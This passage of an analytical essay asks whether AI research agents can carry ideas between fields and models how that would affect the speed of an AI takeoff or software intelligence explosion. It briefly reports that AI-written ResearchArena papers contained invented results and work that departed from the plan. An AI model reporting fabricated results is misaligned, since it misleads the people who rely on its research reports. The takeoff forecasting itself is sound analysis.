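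This pattern would especially hurt imported ideas, which often look poor in a first small test. However, neither question obviously needed an outside idea, and two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that several members of their team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly moving among hypotheses, and had little left when it finally scaled one up. Although it handled the money differently, it also made no original contribution.

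None of the 117 ResearchArena papers reached the standard of a leading conference either, although the AI reviewer rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as typical human submissions. The main problems were invented results, experiments too small to support the conclusions, and work that did not follow the plan. The agents used older models than those in the other three tests. Zhang and colleagues chose to check the papers for integrity, not novelty, so their inspection cannot show whether the ideas were too narrow.

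AI companies describe more extensive use of AI in their own laboratories. Anthropic wrote that Claude had produced more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports. OpenAI's next goal is a fully automated researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. These companies benefit from sounding advanced, and outsiders cannot easily check what they count as a decision. If Anthropic's description is right, people still supply the paradigm shifts. Some past shifts came from ideas in other fields, though the transformer did not.

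### Image generation in 2015

The history of diffusion models gives a more specific test of the loop. Suppose someone in early 2015 had set a modern research system to improve image generation on a fixed budget, using only the methods, data and chips of the time. Suppose also one of its agents had proposed the first diffusion model. Whether the system would have kept that model depends on the scorer.

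| Possible scorer | First diffusion model | Best rival | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of handwritten digits | 317 bits | 325 bits (GAN) | Discard |
| Probability of images of overlapping circles | 1.489 bits per pixel | 1.244 bits per pixel | Keep |
| Realism of generated photographs | Colored blobs | Clearer images from GANs | Discard |

Someone who wants better pictures would be least likely to choose the circles. The digit scores were rough estimates based on generated samples and were poor guides. Later in 2015, Lucas Theis, Aäron van den Oord and Matthias Bethge showed that a crude method, which averaged clusters of training digits, could score higher than real digits on the same estimate. A system that chose methods by this score would have discarded diffusion and might have ended up with cluster averages.

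Speed would also have counted against diffusion. A GAN makes an image in one pass through its network, while a 1,000-step diffusion model needs 1,000 passes. If each pass takes a millisecond and scoring requires 10,000 images, generated one at a time, the GAN needs 10 seconds and the diffusion model almost three hours. With a five-minute limit per experiment, the diffusion model would not have received a score.

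If the system had kept diffusion after the first round, it would have had to improve the method for some time before getting good results. If it scored models by likelihood, it would also have rejected the equal weighting of noise levels. That change would have improved the Fréchet inception distance, but the metric did not exist until 2017. A simple keep-or-discard loop would therefore most likely have dropped diffusion in 2015 and spent its budget on GANs, which were the better choice for the next few years.

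People did only somewhat better. Reviewers accepted the 2015 paper for a major conference, but few researchers worked on the idea until 2019. Publication kept the idea available, with almost no effort, before it had proved useful. An automated system could keep that benefit by storing its failures with notes instead of deleting them.

### Affording ideas that pay late

A defender of automated research could reply that the budget in this example reflects the limits of human researchers. People neglect unpromising ideas because testing each one takes months of a researcher's time, whereas agents are cheap and can work in parallel. Suppose that one in 100 distant ideas works, and that testing each takes ten runs like those in TasteVal. Testing 100 ideas would then take 1,000 runs, which would cost about $9.1 million with human experts. With Opus 5.5 it would cost about $282,000, which a large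 AI company could afford every week. The chance that at least one idea works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

Such a system could also retest its failed ideas whenever something new became available. Several of the parts that Ho's team used in 2020 had appeared one by one between 2015 and 2018. Trying each new part with 100 failed ideas, at one run each, would cost $28,200. People seldom do this systematically. Hinton, for example, returned to dropout after seven years because he happened to hear a talk.

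The reply is convincing about cost but less so about how agents choose which ideas to pursue, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied gave up on their best ideas while they still had money and time. Developers can require an agent to continue, but they also have to decide which of thousands of failed ideas to retry, and a judge that is right 60% of the time is of limited help. The calculation also assumes small experiments. Some advantages appear mainly at large scale, as the transformer's did, and large training runs are too expensive to repeat for every shelved idea.

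Competition also discourages retrying old failures, because money spent on them is not available for tuning, which raises the score more reliably. If a company compares two research systems after a month, the one that only tunes will usually be ahead, even if the other would have made the larger discovery in its third year. To benefit from cheap long-range search, the company would have to reserve part of its budget for it and judge the results by a different standard.

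## Whether AI systems can carry ideas between fields

The agents in these tests rarely tried anything from outside machine learning. They may have been unable to, or the tasks may have given them no reason to. Projects that prompt a language model to draw on other fields, or that measure how widely its ideas range, help distinguish these explanations.

### From particle collisions to family trees

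The most detailed example is BootLoops, a collection of programs the physicist Matthew Schwartz built with Claude. Schwartz cites 17 companion papers, on subjects as far apart as string theory, Medicare's quality ratings and the authorship of the Federalist Papers. One transfer, from particle physics to the study of evolution, is simple enough to work through.

To predict what happens when particles collide, physicists evaluate large numbers of *Feynman integrals*. After a change of variables, and leaving out a small correction to the powers, each has the form

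*I* = ∫ *P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)<sup>*a*<sub>1</sub></sup> *P*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)<sup>*a*<sub>2</sub></sup> … d*x*,

where every *P* is a polynomial.

Statisticians meet the same form when they compare hypotheses. The *evidence* for a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all the values its unknown quantities could have. Schwartz's example is a coin that lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with a probability of 1/2<sup>10</sup>, or 1/1,024. If the coin has an unknown bias *x*, and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the evidence is

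*Z* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*<sup>8</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup> d*x* = 1/495.

The tosses are 1,024/495, or about 2.1, times as probable if the coin has an unknown bias as they are if it is fair, which is only weak evidence against a fair coin. The polynomials here are *x* and 1 − *x*, and their powers are the numbers of heads and tails.

Physicists evaluate only a few such integrals and get the rest from rules that connect integrals whose powers differ by whole numbers. For the coin, one more head after *k* heads in *n* tosses multiplies *Z* by (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A ninth head on the eleventh toss therefore gives 1/495 × 9/12 = 1/660. Ten such multiplications, starting from *Z* = 1 before any tosses, give 1/495 without integration.

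Biologists who want to know how four species are related choose among three possible branching orders, each with five unknown branch lengths. In the simplest model of mutation, the probability of each pattern of DNA letters across the species is a polynomial in five variables. The probability of the full data is the product of these polynomials, each raised to the number of times its pattern occurs. A BootLoops program written to find the rules for Feynman integrals also finds the rules for these trees without modification. The result for each tree is an exact fraction instead of the usual estimate from random sampling. If two trees explain the data equally well, their fractions are identical, a tie that sampling could never establish.

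This is a modest but direct import from a distant field. The exact method works for four or five species under simple models of mutation, and the computation it needs rises steeply as species are added. Algebraic statisticians had also already written models in this form and evaluated small ones exactly, so part of the connection was known.

### Correct but unremarkable

When asked to look for problems that suited it, Claude connected these calculations to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that the connections were at first often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so he worked with specialists to steer the project toward questions that mattered in their fields. Paul Lewis, one of his coauthors on the evolutionary tree work, had helped write a 2011 paper on estimating the same quantities by sampling.

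The ecology project concerns an idea that ecologists have long debated. Stephen Hubbell proposed that luck may be enough to account for which kinds of tree become more or less common in a forest. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing this against tree counts, but it required too much computation for large forests. Ecologists had other ways to examine the theory. Zinner (2026) recounts in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that Schwartz prompted Claude to look for problems outside physics, and that the search led to Etienne's equation. Using census data from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, they found that the mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than Hubbell's theory allows.

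Schwartz started with methods and looked for problems to apply them to, whereas machine learning researchers have more often started with a problem, such as words missing from a translation program's vocabulary, and looked for a method. A language model's breadth should help with both searches, but the results of the first are easier to check. The model can check whether an integral has the right form, and BootLoops accepts a formula for a Feynman integral only if it matches an independent calculation to at least 30 digits. A problem such as blurry pictures has no mathematical form to match, and the only way to check a proposed remedy is to train a model.

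A related project looked for better methods in economics by running a language model on the published data and code of 4,452 articles (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*). In 496 articles (11%), the model made a calculation more than ten times as fast, with similar or better accuracy, by changing the algorithm or its implementation. Better programming could explain many of these gains, so the 496 cases can't all be counted as ideas imported from other fields. But they suggest that a good deal of published work uses slow methods when a model could find faster ones.

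### Combinations that researchers overlook

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to find ideas that make sense but that nobody is well placed to suggest. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into 273 *idea atoms*. The average paper contains 3.4 atoms. They then trained two small models.

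The *coherence model* learns which atoms belong together. It treats a paper's atoms like the words of a sentence and predicts each one from those before it. A combination of *n* atoms gets the score

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *p*(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

The *availability model* estimates whether existing researchers are likely to think of the combination. During training, the program hides some of the atoms an author has used and learns to match them to the right author using the remaining atoms. It then compares a new combination with each of 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity among the closest authors. Using the median prevents an idea from looking available just because a single author has worked on nearly everything.

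The final ranking is

*F* = (1 − β)*z<sub>C</sub>* + β*z<sub>U</sub>*,

where *z<sub>C</sub>* and *z<sub>U</sub>* measure how far above average a combination is in coherence and in unavailability. Suppose one combination scores 2 for coherence and 0 for unavailability, and another scores 1 and 2. With β at 0, the first wins by 2 to 1. With β at 0.4, the second wins by 1.4 to 1.2.

To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the atoms and both models from papers published before 2025. This gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 possible three-atom combinations. They then counted how many of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers were among the 10,000 they had ranked highest.

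| β | 2025 combinations found | Compared with chance | Found, and never combined before | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 35.9 times | 29 | 2.35 times |
| 0.4 | 453 | 21.4 times | 40 | 3.24 times |
| 0.6 | 31 | 1.5 times | 16 | 1.3 times |

Most of the 35.9-fold success came from combinations that had already appeared in an earlier paper (733 of 762). The best list of new combinations had 40 successes in 10,000. That is clearly better than chance, and some of the other 9,960 may be good ideas that nobody has tried yet.

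However, Artiles and colleagues set β to 0.7 when they generated new ideas, past the point where the forecasts had fallen close to chance. They suggest that less available ideas take longer than a year to appear. That is plausible, but it means the forecasts do not yet support setting β to 0.7.

Artiles and colleagues also argue that ordinary prompting mostly recombines familiar ideas. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the full list of atoms and asked each model 300 separate times for a novel, feasible combination. Allowing for overlap, Claude's 300 combinations amounted to about 56 distinct ideas and Gemini's to about 97, compared with 225 for the new method and 250 for random choice. Both models often proposed combinations involving interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

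Much of this repetition came from how Claude was prompted. When Claude produced all 300 combinations in a single request, where it could see what it had already suggested, the number of distinct ideas rose to 198. Even then, 82% of the combinations shared two of their three atoms with another on the list, compared with 51% for the new method.

The drift toward familiar subjects can continue after an idea is chosen. Artiles and colleagues had an automated research system develop ten of Claude's ideas into reports. Two of the ideas were about interpretability, but eight of the finished reports were. The sample is small, but it suggests that an idea from another field could also be lost during development. A system could start with an idea from control engineering and, through many small revisions, turn it into something more common in its language model's training data.

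Ten raters gave the new method's individual ideas the same average score for quality as Claude's. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

Every atom came from papers about language models, so the method has not yet been tested on ideas from distant fields. Artiles and colleagues estimate that covering all of AI would require about 30,000 atoms, which can form about 4.5 trillion combinations of three. They scored 3.35 million combinations in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, scoring the larger set would take about 38 years, so a search across all the sciences would have to narrow down the combinations before scoring them.

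### How experts rate distant ideas

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) tested SciMuse, a system that used GPT-4 to propose joint projects between two researchers. Some pairs were at the same institute, and others worked in entirely different fields. At Germany's Max Planck Society, 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 proposals from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting), each judging projects that involved their own work. The average rating was 2.4 and the most common was 1, but 24.9% of the proposals received a 4 or 5.

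Gu and Krenn tried to improve the proposals with a map of 123,128 scientific concepts, which linked two concepts if they appeared in the same paper. For some proposals they gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that the map predicted would attract citations, for others a random pair, and for the rest only the titles of the two researchers' papers. The shares rated 4 or 5 were 23%, 25% and 26% respectively, so the map did not help.

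Proposals that joined more distant researchers received lower ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.22. The reason is unclear, because a project far from the rater's own work may seem dull whether or not it crosses disciplines. Either way, a research system that relied on experts to choose among its ideas would put distant ones at a disadvantage. Gu and Krenn trained a small network on the ratings to score proposals automatically. Experts had rated about half of its top choices 4 or 5, twice the usual rate. A network trained this way could easily learn to prefer nearby ideas too.

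The low average does not show that the model was worse than people. Seven doctoral students wrote 148 proposals from the same kind of material, with ten minutes for each and no internet. Six group leaders in physics-related fields, who did not know the source of each proposal, gave an interest rating of 4 or 5 to 29% of the students' proposals, 25% of GPT-4's and 33% of GPT-5.2's. The differences are within the margin of error. The ratings also don't show whether a project would succeed, since an interesting one can fail.

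*No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes an experiment in which AI agents at 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Raters who didn't know which studies were the agents' scored them higher than recent human papers for rigor but lower for novelty and significance. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's 2024 study, experts had found a model's ideas more novel than people's, but they were judging proposals, which might lose some novelty as agents carry them out.

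Models also have trouble working out where ideas come from. *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026) tested 14 AI research systems on questions about which earlier ideas a piece of research built on. The best system answered 27.3% of them exactly right. A system may therefore have read the literature of two fields and still have a poor grasp of what one took from the other.

### Borrowing in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether a borrowed tool works, because a proof is either valid or not. One BootLoops result resolves a question about the Watson integral, which gives the chance that a random walker on a three-dimensional grid returns to its starting point. In 1939 G. N. Watson evaluated the integral for a walker that moves at the same rate along all three axes. Later mathematicians found that if two of the rates are equal, the integral is a product of two complete elliptic integrals,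 a well-studied kind of function. Nobody knew whether such a formula existed for three different rates.

Schwartz, who is preparing a paper on the problem with Noam Elkies and Thomas Grimm, reports a proof that the general Watson integral is not a product of two complete elliptic integrals. A complete elliptic integral satisfies a differential equation of order 2, meaning one with no derivatives beyond the second, so a product of two such integrals satisfies an equation of order 4. The general Watson integral satisfies no equation below order 5.

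The program that found the equation and proved that no simpler one exists was written for Feynman integrals and reused for evolutionary trees. Its underlying technique came from computer algebra, a branch of mathematics and computer science, so the physics project supplied a working program more than an unfamiliar idea.

The most famous AI-assisted proof of 2026, that of the Riemann hypothesis, is harder to classify. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it and a more general version, and produced a computer-checked form of the argument. Willison (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

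Experts cannot yet say what was new in the general proof or which branches of mathematics it drew on. According to Torres, mathematicians are organizing to extract a readable argument from the machine-checked version, which no one yet understands. The usual evidence of borrowing, such as citations and the inventor's recollections, may be missing or incomplete for proofs of this kind, so an AI system could import an idea from a distant branch without anyone noticing for some time.

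### Borrowing in machine learning

There is much less evidence that AI systems have imported ideas into machine learning itself. Jaffe and Sherburn's strongest entries contained no surprising ideas from other fields, and the AI Scientist's paper that used a theory of data compression scored poorly.

These results are weak evidence that models cannot carry ideas between fields. Nobody told the agents in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments to search physics or biology, whereas Schwartz asked Claude to look in other fields. A comparable effort in machine learning would start with a known weakness in current models and ask for methods from many distant fields, with enough computation to test each one properly. AI companies are best placed to do this, but they have commercial reasons not to publish a borrowed method that works.

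### A model trained on old text

A more direct test would be to train a language model only on text from before a documented import, describe the problem that researchers faced at the time, and see whether the model came up with the same solution. For diffusion models, the text would end in 2014, when Jarzynski's equation, annealed importance sampling and Feller's result on reversing a diffusion process were already in print. The prompt would explain the trouble with normalizing constants without mentioning thermodynamics.

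To match the 2015 import from thermodynamics, the model would have to describe a process that gradually turns data into noise and a way to train a network to reverse it. Naming thermodynamics alone would be too easy a standard, because it would supply only loose inspiration.

One success would prove little, because a model that makes enough suggestions will eventually name the right one. Suppose the test covers 20 imports, and for each the model may name 10 of the 252 subfields in the OpenAlex catalog. Ten random picks would include the right subfield about 4% of the time (10/252), for an average of 0.8 successes per test. Five or more successes would happen by luck in only about one test in 1,000. Guesses weighted toward the fields that machine learning papers already cite would be a fairer comparison, and would succeed more often than random picks.

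The test should also include imports that failed, such as the many optimization methods named after animals. A model that recommended these as confidently as the successful ones would know ideas from many fields but show poor judgment about which were useful. Sternlicht and Hope's collection could supply candidates for both the successes and the failures.

Recent imports would make the best test cases. A model trained only on text from before 1960, to test whether it could connect control engineering to neural networks, would have far less to learn from and might fail simply because it was a poor model. Later text is also hard to keep out of the training data, since websites update old pages without changing their dates. The wording of the problem can also give away the answer, because the people who write it know which answer they are looking for.

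Two existing experiments include parts of this test. Artiles and colleagues forecast 2025 papers using scores from models trained only on earlier papers, but those models ranked combinations of ideas from a single field and did not have to solve a problem. Epoch AI asked models to match a training method published after the models were trained, but that method came from within machine learning.

Epoch's approach could be extended cheaply, without training a special model. Whenever someone publishes a successful import from a distant field, testers could give the original problem to existing models that have no internet access and whose training ended before then. Collecting enough cases might take years, since the state-space equations are the only clear import from a distant field into language models since 2015.

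The model should also have a budget for experiments, because it has to pursue an imported idea as well as propose it. If a model trained on text through 2014 never proposed diffusion, that would count against the view that reading every field is enough. If it proposed diffusion but dropped it after seeing the first blurred images, the problem would be how it chose among its ideas.

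## What this means for takeoff speed

Most models of takeoff treat research as a single activity, whether its ideas come from inside or outside machine learning. In the standard model, research effort improves AI software, better software supplies more research effort, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if effort grows faster than difficulty.

### The feedback loop

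Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the model with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the chips can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next doubling instead takes 3 papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. The full series adds up to 8 months, so the model predicts infinite progress by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. It means progress would keep accelerating until it reached a limit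 the model leaves out.

The general version is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> *E*<sup>λ</sup>,

where *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is research effort. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra researchers speed up progress more. Once AI does all the research, effort is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises as the software improves if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the example, *r* is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples each time and 1.7 if it rises by half.

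Forethought estimated from past progress that *r* was about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because that progress had come while researchers' computing power grew every year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the 90% interval extends below 1. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make each doubling take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

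The λ estimate of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would immediately make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers often duplicate one another's work. Ord treats 1 as the maximum because of this duplication. The estimate may exceed 1 because computing power grew over the same years. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months.

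Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that the loop would sustain itself only if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude, and Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% a point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). People tend to overestimate such gains, so the true figure is probably lower, but it also seems to be rising.

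The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

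Forecasters responded quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who asked in 2025 why language models had made no new connections between facts, expects superintelligence by 2030. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition is doubtful, since a doubled pace could also be a one-time gain.

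### When some ideas must come from outside

Suppose that a year of progress at the old pace consists of nine months of work that automation speeds up tenfold, and three months of waiting for ideas from other fields, which arrive no faster than before. If nothing can replace the outside ideas, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.25 + 0.75/10) = 3.1.

Even if AI did its nine months of work instantly, the three months of waiting would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed fourfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

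If ideas from within machine learning can fully replace the outside ones, the two contributions add up to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.75, with no ceiling. Economists often use a formula between these extremes, in which each kind of idea can partly make up for a shortage of the other. It gives 10<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 5.6, also with no ceiling.

| Share that needs outside ideas | Speed-up, no replacement | Speed-up, partial replacement | Speed-up, full replacement | Ceiling with no replacement |
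|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.4 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 25 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 5.6 | 7.75 | 4 |
| 46% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

The 4% and 46% are the strict and broad shares of award-winning papers, which are only rough substitutes for shares of research time. Whether other ideas can replace the outside ones changes the result threefold at 46% but hardly matters at 4%. The doubled pace at Anthropic is already close to the ceiling of 2.2 for a 46% share with no replacement. A much faster pace would rule out that combination, unless AI had also sped up the borrowing.

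The history of machine learning mostly suggests that the field can produce its own substitutes for outside ideas, though often after a delay. Song and Ermon arrived at diffusion models without the thermodynamic framework, Rumelhart's group derived backpropagation without control theory, and later deep networks were trained without Boltzmann machines. Automation would shorten these delays if they depend on research effort. At ten times the pace, the four years between the two routes to diffusion would shrink to about five months.

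The historical record is biased, however, because historians can study only the replacements that people found. If machine learning has lacked an outside idea for decades and nobody has noticed, there is no paper about it. Outside ideas also seem harder to replace when they lead researchers to a problem than when they supply a method. Without Klopf's theory of neurons, for example, Barto and Sutton might never have studied learning from reward.

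A shortage of outside ideas could be hard to see at first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar case in which AI improves one part of the training process but not another. If the computing costs of the two parts add up, overall efficiency *A* follows

1/*A* = 1/*A*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*A*<sub>2</sub>,

where AI improves only *A*<sub>2</sub>. If both start at 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. A tenfold improvement in *A*<sub>2</sub> raises it to 0.91, but no further improvement can take it past 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Someone who measured only the early part could mistake it for the start of a takeoff.

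### Why slow outside fields may matter less than they seem to

Estimates of *r* usually compare software progress with the number of researchers in AI. Chan and colleagues note that this can omit people in neighboring fields whose work also contributed. The omission could make the estimates too high or too low, depending on how fast those fields grew.

Suppose outside research supplies a quarter of the effective effort in the partial-replacement formula, and the measured *r* is 1.39, the ratio of the averages above. If the outside fields grew as fast as AI research in the past but won't grow after automation, the relevant *r* is 0.75 × 1.39, or about 1.04. This is barely above the 1 needed for acceleration, and an outside share above 28% would bring it below that threshold. If the outside fields hardly grew in the past, no correction is needed, because AI researchers achieved the measured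 progress without much growth in those fields.

The past was closer to that second assumption. Staff at the leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the number of US researchers grew 100-fold over seven decades, or about 7% a year. The historical estimates therefore already include most of the effect of slow growth in other sciences. But the computing power used for training grew four- to fivefold a year, so a future with a fixed stock of chips would differ from the past much more than one in which physics and psychology continue at their usual pace.

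### Automating one science or many

In a 2026 working paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modeled a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Cunningham and colleagues give the condition for acceleration in terms of a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which research in sector *i* speeds up when the technology of sector *j* improves by 1%. Progress accelerates without outside help if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than 1. This eigenvalue measures the strength of all the feedback in the network, including indirect feedback, such as AI helping physicists who then help improve AI.

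With only two sectors, AI and the rest of science, four numbers matter:

| | Effect of better AI | Effect of progress in other sciences |
|---|---|---|
| On AI research | *a* | *b* |
| On other sciences | *c* | *d* |

If *a* and *d* are both below 1, neither sector can accelerate alone. Together they accelerate if

*bc* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

For example, suppose *a* is 0.9, *d* is 0.5, and *b* and *c* are both 0.3. The left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.05, so progress accelerates, and the largest eigenvalue is about 1.06. If AI speeds up only AI research, *c* is 0 and the condition fails. AI's growth rate then settles at *b*/(1 − *a*) times that of the other sciences, or three times in this example, however many AI researchers the field has.

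Better borrowing would raise *b*. If *b* doubled to 0.6 while *c* stayed at 0, AI's growth rate would settle at six times that of the other sciences instead of three, but AI would not accelerate indefinitely. That would require AI to speed up the other sciences too. If *a* is above 1, though, AI research accelerates by itself whatever the other numbers are.

The network model can therefore support any of the three views, depending mainly on *a*. If *a* is above 1, the field can sustain acceleration with its own ideas. If *a* is a little below 1, sustained acceleration requires outside ideas, and models trained on the literature of every field help most if laboratories also use them to produce new results. The estimates of *r* leave both possibilities open. Chan and colleagues add that in Davidson and his coauthors' model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could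 cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate.

### Ideas already published and ideas still to come

Many ideas from outside machine learning are already in print, and an AI system could search them as fast as its chips allow. New ones arrive at the pace of the other sciences, which depends on people and often on laboratories.

In a queue, the number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. The same rule gives a rough size for the stock of useful outside ideas that machine learning has not yet adopted. If such ideas appear at a steady rate and machine learning adopts them after 20 years on average, about 20 years' supply is waiting at any time. Twenty years is a cautious figure, since the delay was 18 years for Jarzynski's equation, 21 for byte-pair encoding, and about 60 for paging and the state-space equations.

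At ten times the old pace, machine learning would use ten years' supply of ideas from other fields each year, while only one year's supply arrived. A 20-year stock would last about 2.2 years (20/9) and support 22 years' worth of progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed there was a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Ten years' progress in one year would use only about half the stock.

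This is the strongest argument for the view that a language model's wide reading would sustain a takeoff. But it assumes that AI can find and develop the right ideas, and so far there is little documentation of AI bringing ideas into machine learning itself. Some ideas also couldn't be used until other technology had advanced. Control engineers' state-space equations, for example, were of little use for language until researchers had large neural networks and fast chips. If most delays happened for this reason, faster reading would bring in fewer ideas than the rule suggests.

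New ideas from laboratories are harder to speed up. Better AI might have helped Leon Kamin design his blocking experiment, but the animals would not have learned any faster. The next table shows the time needed for ten years' worth of progress if a quarter of it depends on ideas from other fields.

| How the outside quarter is supplied | Rest is ten times as fast | Rest is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
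| Home-grown ideas replace it | 1.3 years | Almost no time |
| AI finds it in the stock, ten times as fast as people did | 1 year | 0.25 years |
| Other fields supply it on request, at the old pace | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Every step needs a newly published idea | 10 years | 10 years |

The last row assumes that machine learning has already been using every useful idea from other fields as soon as it appeared, and so has none in reserve, which is unlikely given the long delays in past borrowing. This assumption is more pessimistic than the one in the example that gave a ceiling of 4, where researchers in other fields could answer each request in the time they used to take.

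For takeoff to happen in months, researchers would have to replace ideas from other fields or find them already published. If even a quarter of progress depends on new laboratory work that nothing can replace, ten years of progress would take at least two and a half years. That would still be fast by historical standards, but it would give governments and companies more time to respond.

### Chips, training time and parallel work

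Computing power for experiments may limit takeoff speed more than the supply of outside ideas does. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for chips. In their main model, researchers are a strong substitute for chips, so more AI researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. In a second model, where experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, researchers can hardly substitute for chips at all, and ten times as many researchers would achieve little without more chips.

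The same data thus support opposite forecasts, and the choice between them depends on whether small experiments can predict what works at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason to doubt that they can, which is that much of the past gain may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales, as the transformer does. On the other hand, since 2012 the computing power for experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude and the research workforce by perhaps three or four. If progress required a fixed ratio of chips to researchers, this uneven growth should have left one of them mostly idle.

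The compute limit does not favor any of the three views about where ideas come from, because a company with too few chips could not test ideas from within machine learning or from other fields.

Ord highlights the generation time, his term for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. Growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. If every generation took three months and was twice as capable as the last, capability would grow 16-fold a year, which is a very fast but constant rate. Companies can shorten the loop by improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

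The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because some steps have to wait for others. He calls the means of dividing and recombining work "parallelization technology". If it improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard forecast of explosive growth is unchanged. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower. If it improves only at an ordinary exponential rate, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

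Nobody has measured well how many agents can work on a research problem before additional ones mostly repeat the others' work. Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. He also argues that copies of one model share biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. On this account, ideas from other fields are valuable even if none is indispensable, because they give the copies different things to try. This supports the view that a well-read model can supply the ideas progress needs, provided its developers can make the copies use different parts of what they have read. Trammell expects developers to manage this eventually.

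### Hanson and Yudkowsky

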